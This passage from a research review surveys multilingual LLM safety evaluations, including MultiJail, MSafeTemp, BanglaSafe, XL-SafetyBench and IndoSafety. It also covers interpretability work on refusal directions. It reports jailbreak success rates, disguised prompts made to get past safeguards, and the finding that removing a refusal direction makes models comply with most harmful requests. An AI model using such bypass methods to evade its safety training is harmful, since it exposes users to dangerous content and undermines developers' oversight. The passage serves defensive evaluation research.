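Deng and colleagues had a similar experience while building MultiJail. Their pilot used only the 15 requests from OpenAI's report, which OpenAI had chosen because they could get past safeguards. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. With all 315 requests, the rates were 4.3% and 14.9%. The pilot also used machine translation and more languages, but the choice of requests is probably the main difference. On the full set, machine translation raised ChatGPT's average unsafe rate across the nine languages only from 10.2% to 11.2%.

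The effect of language also depends on the subject of the request. ChatGPT did especially badly on questions about weapons in Bengali and about substance abuse in Thai. A test set with many weapons questions would make Bengali look worse relative to Thai than one with many drug questions. Developers who want to know which language needs more refusal data should look at the results by subject before deciding what to write.

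Results also depend on how many versions of a request the researchers try. Each HarmBench request had roughly 870 versions across languages and wordings. Qwen3.5's average unsafe rate was only 0.4%, but for 42% of the requests it refused in the original English, at least one version drew an unsafe answer. For Olmo, Llama and Apertus-70B, that share was 100%. The share reflects whether a determined person with many attempts would eventually succeed, so it can be much higher than the average, which reflects a typical request. GPT-4's 79% is also a share of this kind, so comparing it with a newer model's average exaggerates how much has changed.

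### A joint test by government institutes

Most of these studies come from small academic teams that can't read all the languages they test. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which speakers of the languages read the replies themselves. AI safety institutes and other official bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They published the results in January 2026, identifying the models only as Model A and Model B.

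The full set has 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Some languages had only part of the set. Annotators judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of Model A's responses and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10% to 15% of it.

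That gap is much smaller than the one Aziz and colleagues found, but the two measures differ because an acceptable response need not be a refusal and some of the prompts were harmless. The absence of languages like Khmer or Sinhala also helps keep the gap small. A smaller version of Gemma 2 was also the steadiest of the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested.

English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, Model A's acceptability in English was about 8% lower than in its best other language, and Model B's was about 14% lower. In many of the English privacy failures, the model gave a warning and then helped anyway. Comparing English with the best of nine languages exaggerates the gap, though, because one of the nine will often score higher by chance.

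The two models were weakest on attempts to override their instructions. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of them responded acceptably to these attempts only about half the time. In Swahili, the models differed by as much as 31 percentage points within a single category. A developer who chose between them by their English results could end up with a much less safe Swahili product.

Comparisons between languages in this exercise also depend on who did the rating. Each institute rated one to three languages, so a strict team could make its languages look less safe. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the disagreements between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, which suggests that strictness played a fairly small part. However, they used results from a single run per language, and most languages had few annotators.

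The models often responded acceptably to a request in English but not in Cantonese, or the reverse. Both happened about equally often, so the overall rates in the two languages were similar. Refusal data that targeted only the average gap would therefore fix nothing in Cantonese, and Cantonese speakers would still get harmful answers to questions that the same model handles well in English.

### When translation changes what is tested

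A model that barely understands a language can look safer in it because many of its replies are invalid rather than unsafe. Deng and colleagues also ran MultiJail on Vicuna, an early open model with no specific safety training. It gave unsafe answers to 57.1% of requests in English but only 28.8% in the three low-resource languages. The drop came from invalid replies, which made up 61.8% of its replies in those languages, and not from greater caution. Llama 2, which did have safety training, had the lowest average rate of unsafe answers in the study (2.8%), but 22.5% of its replies were invalid, rising to 44.4% in Thai.

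A model can have a high unsafe rate even in a language it handles poorly. SeaLLM-v2, which was trained for Southeast Asian languages but not for Swahili, gave unsafe answers to 30.5% of requests in Swahili. Another 64.1% of its answers were invalid, and only 5.4% were safe. Its unsafe rates were much lower in Javanese (6.0%) and Thai (4.4%), where it did better than both ChatGPT and GPT-4. By MultiJail's classification, Javanese has as little text online as Swahili, so the contrast between them suggests that a developer's decision to train for a language can matter more than the language's resource tier.

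An irrelevant reply can result from the model, the translation, or both. The joint exercise includes a Telugu version of a question about whether a man in Yokohama is someone's biological parent. One model answered in a mixture of Telugu and English, invented a film career for the man, and then gave a biography of the actress Reese Witherspoon. The reply disclosed nothing private about the man, so it would pass as a success in a simple count of harmful answers, although the annotators could see that the model hadn't understood the question.

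Even a perfect translation may not preserve the harm. One copyright prompt in the joint exercise concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese annotators judged responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright in Eliot's work expired at the start of 2016. A model that refused to reproduce the poem would have passed the test as its English authors intended, even though the request was legal in Canada.

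## Tests with localised and natively written prompts

Tests that translate English requests leave out many local harms, as Lemofouet and colleagues also conclude from their review. They may also be too easy, so that models look safer in Bengali or Swahili than they are, as *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues. The paper reports no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 machine-translated prompts in five other languages. It treats the 35 as a lower bound because the prompts were translated but not localised. Its evidence is that English-centred guard models did much worse on fully localised African material. Guard models are classifiers, though, and chatbots might behave differently.

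### The same request with a local name in it

MSafeTemp, the template collection, allows a close comparison because a translated prompt and a localised one can share a template. In the driver's license example, the two would differ only in whether they named a generic "transport office" or the Kenyan authority. Neuwinger and colleagues put both kinds of harmful prompt to seven models and had the same judge model grade the answers. These are the shares of unsafe answers, averaged over 58 languages for the HarmBench requests and 43 for those from WildGuardMix:

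| Model | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localised | WildGuardMix, translated | WildGuardMix, localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.2% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Apertus-70B | 13.1% | 5.9% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
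| Apertus-8B | 10.1% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 8.7% |

On HarmBench, localising clearly lowered the rate for five of the seven models. The rate for gpt-oss-20b barely changed, and the rate for Apertus-8B rose by about two points, though in a later run the rise was only about one point, which could be chance. On WildGuardMix, localising clearly lowered the rate for six of the seven models, and Olmo stayed level. The strongest evidence that localising can make a test harder comes from a smaller Olmo model, Olmo-3-7B, whose rate on HarmBench rose from 21.9% to 27.3%.

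If translated tests generally made models look too safe, most of these numbers would go up. But the two sets of prompts may not be fully comparable. Neuwinger and colleagues describe them as sharing templates, yet the translated averages here are almost identical to the averages for all translated prompts, so they probably include many requests for which no local entry was suitable. A template about a persecuted minority has an obvious place for a local name, while one about computer viruses may not. If models refuse requests about minorities more readily, localised prompts would look easier even if the local names had no effect.

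The localising step also allowed the generator to reword the sentence around the new name, so two things changed at once.

### Equal failure rates, different failures

A follow-up experiment removes both problems. Neuwinger and colleagues regenerated the localised prompts with the wording frozen, changing only the entry and whatever the grammar required. They then compared three versions of the same requests in the same twelve languages, using two models:

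| Version of the request | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic entry | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local entry, sentence reworded | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Local entry, wording fixed | 13.1% | 13.3% |

When the wording stayed the same, using a local name had little effect on how often the models failed. It raised the failure rate by about two points for one model and lowered it by less than one point for the other.

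It may have had more effect on which requests they failed on. The researchers measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of requests that fail in both versions by the number that fail in at least one. The index is 0 when the versions share no failures and 1 when all their failures are the same.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10 of 100 requests with generic entries and to 10 of the same 100 with local entries, and that 6 requests get unsafe answers in both versions. Fourteen requests then get an unsafe answer in at least one version, so the index is 6/14, or about 0.43. The failure rate is 10% in both versions, but someone who ran only the generic one would miss 4 of the 14 requests.

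The real values were close to this example, at 0.45 for one model and 0.40 for the other. About 45% of the requests that failed in only one version failed only with local entries. Localised prompts were therefore no harder overall, but they exposed failures that this set of translated prompts had missed. Developers therefore have reason to test with both kinds and to be wary of treating a good score on translated prompts as evidence about any particular local request.

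The experiment does not establish Neuwinger and colleagues' further claim that translation alone cannot reach the failures that local entries expose, because the failures from two batches of generic entries might overlap just as little. Another of their results suggests this is possible, because trying only one entry per template misses roughly half of the templates that fail with at least one entry. A fairer test would compare the generic prompts with a second generic batch. If that overlap were also about 0.4, the extra failures would come from trying more versions of each request, local or not.

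The experiment may also understate the effect of culture, because a language model supplied the local entries, and an insult that no model has learned could be much harder to recognise.

### Language and style in Bengali

BanglaSafe has 879 prompts covering 17 categories of harm in Bangladesh, none of them adapted from English requests. A native speaker wrote 309 of the prompts in Bengali or English. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, and native speakers reviewed them line by line. Islam and colleagues gave every prompt to 18 models, which produced 15,822 answers.

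The prompts come in five versions that differ in language and style. A judge model sorted the answers into refusals, answers that discussed only law or policy, partly unsafe answers that described methods in general terms, and strictly harmful answers with specific, usable detail.

| Version of the prompts | Unsafe or partly unsafe | Strictly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, another style | 53.4% | 20.8% |
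| Formal Bengali | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Colloquial Bengali | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Bengali, a third style | 55.7% | 14.0% |

On matched prompts, the share of unsafe or partly unsafe answers was 13 percentage points higher in formal Bengali than in English. The gap between formal and colloquial Bengali was 17 points, so on average style had a larger effect than language.

The 13 points reflect style as well as language, though, because the formal Bengali prompts differ from the English ones in both. With colloquial Bengali prompts, models would have appeared about five points safer than in English. Researchers who test only one style of a language could get either result and attribute it to the language.

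The choice of measure matters as much. English does worse than every Bengali version if only strictly harmful answers count. Formal Bengali drew many more partly unsafe answers, which made up half of the total, but fewer answers with specific detail. Whether the partly unsafe or the harmful answers matter more depends on how much damage a general description can do, which varies by subject. The human annotators often disagreed about whether an answer was partly unsafe or harmful.

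The averages also conceal large differences between models. These are the shares of unsafe or partly unsafe answers for six of the 18:

| Model | English | Formal Bengali | Colloquial Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14.5% | 87.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18.5% | 90.8% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5% | 37.9% | 14.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 93.6% | 97.1% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.2% | 83.3% | 48.4% |
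| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.4% | 42.5% | 25.3% |

Seventeen of the 18 models did worse in formal than in colloquial Bengali, but the effect of language was less consistent. For six models, including the first three in the table, switching from English to formal Bengali raised the rate by more than the gap between the two Bengali styles. For six others, including Llama, the same switch lowered it. Because these effects partly cancel, the average understates how much language matters for a model such as Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose developer would have had almost no warning of the Bengali results from testing in English.

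### Human-written and machine-assisted prompts

In BanglaSafe, models gave unsafe or partly unsafe answers to 47.6% of the prompts written by a native speaker and 56.9% of the machine-assisted ones. The human-written set contains slightly more colloquial prompts, but that accounts for less than half a percentage point of the gap.

The two sets also cover different cases, which may explain more of the difference. Or Claude may have written prompts that are easy for models to answer. The same Claude model was the judge, although Islam and colleagues report similar overall results with a Google model as judge. The headline rate of 53.6% for the whole benchmark depends partly on the generated prompts, so 47.6% is the safer figure to quote for natively written ones. Since one person wrote the human set, the comparison does not show that native writing makes a test easier in general.

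Local detail within the prompts had no consistent effect either. More than half of the prompts refer to a real incident in Bangladesh. These drew unsafe answers about as often as prompts that describe the same kind of harm in general terms, with a difference of 0.8 points. In single categories, the rate for prompts that cite an incident ranged from 29 points higher to 16 points lower. As in MSafeTemp, changes in opposite directions averaged out to near zero.

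BanglaSafe has no harmless prompts in the same styles for comparison. A low rate in colloquial Bengali could mean that models recognise harm better in that style, or that they refuse more requests of every kind. Llama-3.2-3B has the lowest overall rate, at 3.9%, and it refused 90% of the prompts. The test does not measure whether it would also refuse harmless requests, such as one to explain the law on dowries.

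Informal language can cause false alarms. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 guard models on text from Singapore, some of it in Singlish, the local English-based creole. Singaporeans may talk about jumping onto the metro track when they are just frustrated, and most of the guard models flagged the phrase as serious self-harm.

### Ten countries with their own prompts

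XL-SafetyBench covers more places than BanglaSafe but is harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models on 450 harmful prompts for each of ten countries, using one main language per country. They disguised the requests to get past safeguards and kept versions that had already worked on another model. These prompts therefore succeed much more often than plain requests do in other tests, and the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary user would encounter.

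The average attack success rate was lowest for the United States (34.5%) and highest for the United Arab Emirates (57.0%), followed by South Korea (52.8%). The rates do not follow the amount of text online in each language, since attacks succeeded less often in Indonesian (38.7%) and Turkish (39.1%) than in German (43.9%) or Spanish (48.3%).

Differences between models were far larger than differences between countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.8% and Mistral Large 3 averaged 98.8%. Grok 4.20 had one of the widest gaps between countries, with 3.1% for the United States and 48.2% for Spain. By contrast, Llama 4 Maverick had a lower rate for the United Arab Emirates (68.7%) than for the United States (94.0%).

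A gap between two countries in this test could come from the language, the culture, or one set of prompts being better disguised than the other. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate language from culture with only one country per language. They used a multilingual knowledge exam to check whether general ability in each language explained the gaps. Models with higher scores tended to have lower attack success rates, but the correlation weakened from −0.47 to −0.03 once the researchers removed the overall differences between models and between languages.

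Comparisons within a country are more informative because the language stays the same. The models gave unsafe answers to 44.2% of prompts about harms common to all ten countries and 45.3% of prompts about country-specific harms. Grok had the largest gap, 4.3 points, and two models did slightly better on the country-specific harms.

A gap of about one point suggests that harms specific to one country are barely harder than familiar ones. However, the shared prompts also contain local details, so the result does not show how either kind of prompt would compare with a plain translation from English.

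The team also tested 27 models built for particular countries, and some of the lowest rates of unsafe answers among them were due to muddled replies rather than refusals. CroissantLLM, a small French model, gave unsafe answers to only 8.0% of prompts, but 62.9% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent and only 29.1% were real refusals. India's Sarvam-105B gave unsafe answers to 34.7% of prompts but properly refused 63.7%.

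### One country, five language varieties

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar et al., 2025) changed the language of its prompts while keeping the country and content the same. The team began with 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian. Of these, 1,042 concern specifically Indonesian matters such as local religions and disputed history. The team wrote 321 of those by hand and generated the rest with a language model. They machine-translated the other prompts from English datasets, and a native speaker corrected and localised the translations.

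The researchers then made versions of 500 of the prompts in colloquial Indonesian and in three regional languages, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers corrected first drafts produced by Google Translate or GPT-4o. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for some of the ten models. For each model, the team left out languages it does not support.

| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
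|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 13.6% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 19.2% |
| SEA-LION-v3 | 11.0% | 14.0% | 25.0% | 25.8% | – |
| SahabatAI | 13.6% | 19.8% | 26.6% | 34.8% | – |
| Sailor2-8B | 40.2% | 32.8% | 39.2% | 35.6% | – |

Most of these models did worse in the regional languages than in formal Indonesian, even though the requests were the same. A model built for a region is not necessarily safer there. SahabatAI, built for Indonesia, had a rate in Sundanese two and a half times its rate in formal Indonesian. Sailor2, built for Southeast Asia, did badly in every language and slightly worse in formal Indonesian than in Sundanese.

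Colloquial Indonesian prompts usually led to slightly less safe responses than formal ones, the opposite of the Bengali result. The two studies define "formal" and "colloquial" differently, so the results do not contradict each other, but developers should not assume that one style is riskier in every language.

Azmi and colleagues also measured how far the failures in different varieties overlapped, using the Jaccard index under another name. The average over pairs of varieties was 0.34 for SahabatAI and 0.53 for Sailor2. MSafeTemp's 0.40 to 0.45 falls inside that range, although the Indonesian versions kept the same local content and differed only in language. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, but it shows that overlap can fall below one half without any change in cultural content. An overlap that low is therefore not enough by itself to identify a cultural gap.

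The prompts about Indonesian matters were among those that most often drew unsafe answers. SahabatAI failed on 25% to 45% of them, depending on the variety. But these prompts had their own grading rules, under which an answer could count as unsafe for presenting a supernatural belief as scientific fact or for taking one side in an unresolved historical dispute. The higher rates may be due as much to these stricter rules as to any ignorance of Indonesia.

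### Which differences come from culture

To attribute a failure to culture, researchers need to keep the language and wording the same and change only the local content. The comparisons in these four studies differ in how close they come:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Can it isolate culture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSafeTemp, wording fixed | Language and sentence | Generic or local entry | Yes, but only the effect of the entry |
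| BanglaSafe, English and formal Bengali | The Bangladeshi harm | Language and style | No |
| BanglaSafe, formal and colloquial | Harm and language | Style | No |
| XL-SafetyBench, between countries | Half of the harm subcategories | Country, language and prompts | No |
| XL-SafetyBench, shared and country-specific harms | Country and language | Kind of harm | Partly, since both include local details |
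| IndoSafety, five varieties | Country and content | Language variety | No |
| IndoSafety, general and Indonesian prompts | Language | Subject and grading rules | No |

Researchers can also keep the cultural content and change the language, as Choi and colleagues did in the part of XL-SafetyBench that includes the "Legal Landmines" category. In that part, an innocent request contains a detail that would break a local law or cause offence, such as a plan to thank someone in France with chrysanthemums, which the French associate with death.

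On average, the ten leading models identified the problem in 83.2% of short questions about it but in only 49.9% of longer requests where it was a minor detail, so they often failed to apply norms they could identify. Switching the requests into English left the average over seven countries almost unchanged at about 47.5%, which suggests that the language of the request was not the main obstacle, at least in this task. Scores rose by 1.3 to 4.2 points for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan, and fell slightly for Spain, France and Germany.

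For harmful requests, localised prompts mostly drew fewer unsafe answers than translated ones, and the rate of unsafe answers was only about one point higher for country-specific harms than for shared ones. The results so far therefore do not show that translated tests generally understate how often models fail. The main reason to use local tests is that they can cover harms that translated tests leave out.

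A more direct answer would require comparing prompts that native speakers write from scratch with English prompts translated into the same language. Both sets would need to cover the same harms in the same style, with harmless controls. None of these four benchmarks includes that comparison.

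## Measurements inside models

Researchers can examine the internal state of a downloadable model, meaning the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt. This lets them check whether the model failed to detect the harm in a request or detected it and answered anyway.

### How to compute a harmfulness direction

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B the list has 3,584 entries. Researchers usually record the list for the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has read the whole request. They do this for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

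d = (mean state on harmful prompts) − (mean state on harmless prompts)

This difference is the *harmfulness direction*. Dividing d by its own length gives v, which points the same way but has length 1. A new prompt with internal state h then gets a score by projection onto v:

score = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

Suppose the state had only two numbers, with harmless prompts averaging (0, 0) and harmful ones (10, 0). The direction would lie along the first axis, so only the first number would affect the score, and a prompt with state (7, 4) would score 7.

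Researchers can also change the state while the model is running. To remove the direction, they subtract score × v, which sets the prompt's score to zero. If the model then stops refusing, the direction affects refusal rather than just correlating with it. Adding a multiple of v should make it refuse.

### Directions that work across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a direction computed in one language controls refusals in another. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages to make PolyRefuse, the dataset that Aziz and colleagues later extended. Before computing the direction, they discarded harmful prompts that the model was inclined to answer, so what they call a refusal direction reflects refusal as well as harm.

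Removing the English refusal direction made models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90% in the languages where the models normally refuse. In Yoruba, however, Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests, and removing the English direction raised this to 87%. Adding the direction cut compliance to zero in most languages but only to 28% in Yoruba.

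Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when each prompt's state lies close to its own group and far from the other. In Llama-3.1-8B the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, so weak separation on this measure can't fully explain the failures.

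Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using machine translations and one model, Qwen2.5-14B. These are the shares of harmful requests it complied with:

| Language | Unmodified | English direction added | English direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
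| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 99.8% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 97.7% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 99.1% |

The English direction more than halved compliance even in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions computed from those two languages were much less useful. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed the model's behaviour in English, and in Bashkir it lowered compliance to 72%, when it was expected to raise it. If a model almost never refuses in a language, a direction computed from another language may help there even though a good one can't be computed from that language's own data.

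### High separation but lower scores

Aziz and colleagues pooled prompts from ten high-resource languages to compute a single direction, then used it to score prompts in all 23 of their languages. They report the results as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two harmful prompts score 3 and 5 and two harmless ones score 1 and 4, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

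AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 in all, including some where the models refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

However, AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 100 from all four scores in the example would leave the AUC at 0.75. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) likewise notes that a probe, a simple classifier trained on internal states, can have a high AUC and still be consistently overconfident or underconfident.

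Harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range in which the models refuse. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it.

### Low retention in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues reach a much gloomier conclusion. They subtracted the harmless mean from the harmful mean in English, giving a displacement r_en, and did the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, giving r_t for each target language. They then calculated how much of the English displacement each language retains:

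retained component = (r_en · r_t) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

At 100%, harmful and harmless prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. At zero, their average scores are the same. A negative value means that harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones on average. These are the results for the literal translations:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
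| Mistral-7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only the value for Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%, and half of the values are negative. Prompts that native speakers localised gave values within about three points of these, so local wording seems to make little difference to this measure.

Oppong and colleagues interpret this as the models failing to map harmful prompts in these languages onto the safety boundary they learned in English. They also estimated that the models had, on average, about a 1% chance of beginning with a standard refusal phrase. The estimate was highest for Hausa, at nearly 4%, even though retention there was close to zero or negative, and it was about 0.2% for Swahili. Either retention is a poor guide to refusals or the list of phrases missed many refusals.

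### How both results could be true

A low retained component and a high AUC can occur together. In the two-number example, the English displacement is (10, 0). Suppose harmless prompts in another language also average (0, 0), but harmful ones average (0.8, 3). The retained component is

(10 × 0.8 + 0 × 3) / (10 × 10) = 8%.

Most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts now lies along the second axis, which the English direction does not capture. But suppose the scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 0.2 along the first axis. The group averages, 0.8 and 0, are then four standard deviations apart, and the AUC is about 0.998, which is almost perfect.

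A threshold set for English at 5, halfway between the English averages, would still miss all the harmful prompts in the other language, which score around 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch about 98% of them and wrongly flag about 2% of the harmless ones.

With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.2, retention would still be 8%, but the AUC would fall to about 0.61 and no threshold would work well. Retention compares the size of the gap with English without accounting for how much the scores vary, and AUC doesn't include that comparison, so neither can be calculated from the other.

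This shows that the findings are compatible in principle. It does not explain the actual data, and in the cases that both teams tested, it doesn't even fit. They have two models in common, Llama and Qwen, and two low-resource languages, Amharic and Swahili. Of those four combinations, three have negative retention and the other is the 27% exception. Negative retention would normally put the AUC below 0.5, yet Aziz and colleagues found values well above that in every language. The disagreement must come partly from differences in how the teams made their measurements:

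| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B |
| Low-resource languages | Amharic, Swahili, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | Amharic, Swahili, Hausa, Twi |
| Harmful prompts | Requests from AdvBench and two similar sets, machine-translated | Mainly Do-Not-Answer questions, corrected or localised by native speakers |
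| Harmless prompts | The same everyday instructions in every language | Different datasets for different languages |
| Direction computed from | Ten high-resource languages | English |
| Layer | 10 for Llama, 15 for Qwen, 20 for Gemma | 16 for all models |

The harmless prompts may matter most, because Oppong and colleagues took the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi text and the English ones from a dataset of safety prompts. The Twi displacement may therefore partly reflect the difference between a question and an ordinary sentence, which the English displacement does not contain in the same form. This could lower the retained component, or make it negative, even in a model that recognises the harm.

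Aziz and colleagues also take their harmful and harmless prompts from different sources, but they use the same sources in every language. If the harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones in length or phrasing, translation may preserve that difference and produce a high AUC whether or not the model represents harmfulness.

The choice of layer could also contribute. At the layer Ivanova used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, but the two aligned better several layers later. Measuring at one fixed layer could miss such a signal.

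### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested the weakness in the prompts that Aziz and colleagues used. They trained a probe on English internal states and applied it to nine other languages, with two sets of prompts. The easy set pairs AdvBench requests with everyday instructions. These are so different that prompt length alone gives an AUC of 0.69. The hard set comes from XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program does. The results for Qwen2.5-7B include:

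| Language | AUC, easy set | AUC, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe works in every language on the easy set, but on the hard set it is barely better than guessing in Amharic. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results, with scores of 0.767 in Swahili and 0.547 in Amharic.

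This is a serious objection to the more optimistic reading of Aziz and colleagues' results. An AUC of 0.9 in Amharic may mean only that the model can distinguish a blatant request for help with a crime from a request for a recipe. That ability is still useful, since most tests use blatant requests, but it falls well short of recognising harm as reliably as in English.

Translation errors may explain part of the drop. In the hard set, a single word can determine whether a prompt is harmful, and Balani and Panda used a small translation model that could easily get that word wrong. They checked the translations by converting them back into English and measuring how many short character sequences matched the original. Telugu and Vietnamese matched about equally well, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, a prompt can lose its one decisive word and still match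 closely, so Telugu and Amharic speakers would need to read the translations to check for such errors.

Another possible cause is that the models split words in some languages into many more tokens. Qwen needed about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original. Once Balani and Panda accounted for both this and translation quality, a language's resource tier no longer had a statistically significant effect. However, nine languages are too few to separate the causes.

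### Matched prompts in Indian languages

Results are better for a model whose developer trained it for the languages tested. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an Indian model, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. It used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless counterpart, which reduces the problem of mismatched sources.

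In the middle of the network, the English harmfulness direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with those of the Indian languages, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The English displacement had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages. The retained component equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the lengths, so these figures imply retention of about 53% to 60%. This is far more than Oppong and colleagues found, and it fits the pattern of a shared but weaker signal.

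Kompella and Mahajan also found that recognising harm and producing a refusal are separate steps in this model. The change that accompanies a refusal occurs mainly in late layers and is almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction. When they added the harmfulness direction at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, and 4% of the harmless ones. The harmfulness signal can therefore trigger refusals in these languages, but it is often too weak to do so on its own.

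Refusals in other languages also appear to depend on parts of the model that English uses. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for linked units that contribute to refusals in English and nine other languages. When they disabled the links that a language shared with English, the average rate of unsafe answers outside English rose from 31.4% to 52.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.5% to 91.7% in Qwen3-8B. Disabling an equal number of random links changed almost nothing. Models also tended to be safer to begin with in languages that shared more links with English.

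### Recalibrating with 64 examples

If the only problem in a language is that harmful prompts score too low, a few examples should be enough to correct the threshold. Aziz and colleagues tested this in their six low-resource languages. They trained a simple classifier on internal states from the high-resource languages, using ten directions instead of one. For each target language, they then added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples and reset the threshold. The method adds the harmfulness direction when the classifier labels a prompt harmful and removes it otherwise, without changing the model's weights.

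They measured *selectivity*, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused. They compared their method with two earlier ones, CAST and AdaSteer, which also modify internal states, and gave both the same examples:

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 44% | 10% | 34.0 |
| AdaSteer | 60% | 53% | 6.8 |
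| CAST | 52% | 18% | 33.6 |
| Recalibration, high-resource data only | 54% | 10% | 44.4 |
| Recalibration, plus 64 target-language examples | 67% | 13% | 54.5 |

CAST did no better than the unmodified models, so the fairest measure of the improvement is the 20-point gain over those models. About half of that gain required no examples in the target language.

How much the 64 target-language examples helped depended on the model. They added about four points for both Qwen and Gemma. In Llama, high-resource data alone lowered selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0, and adding the target-language examples raised it to 41.5.

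In a simpler test of the threshold alone, even one or two examples of each kind often improved the classification of prompts. With so few examples, the high-resource direction usually worked better than one computed from the target language, which agrees with Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik. Examples in one low-resource language worked almost as well in another for Gemma, but transferred much less reliably for Llama.

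Many failures remained, and their causes differed between the models. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of the harmful requests that still got through as harmless, so better calibration might catch them. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled about two thirds of the requests that got through as harmful, but the model did not refuse them even with the direction added. This was worst in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful requests but Qwen refused only 32.2%, so more examples for setting the threshold would do little there.

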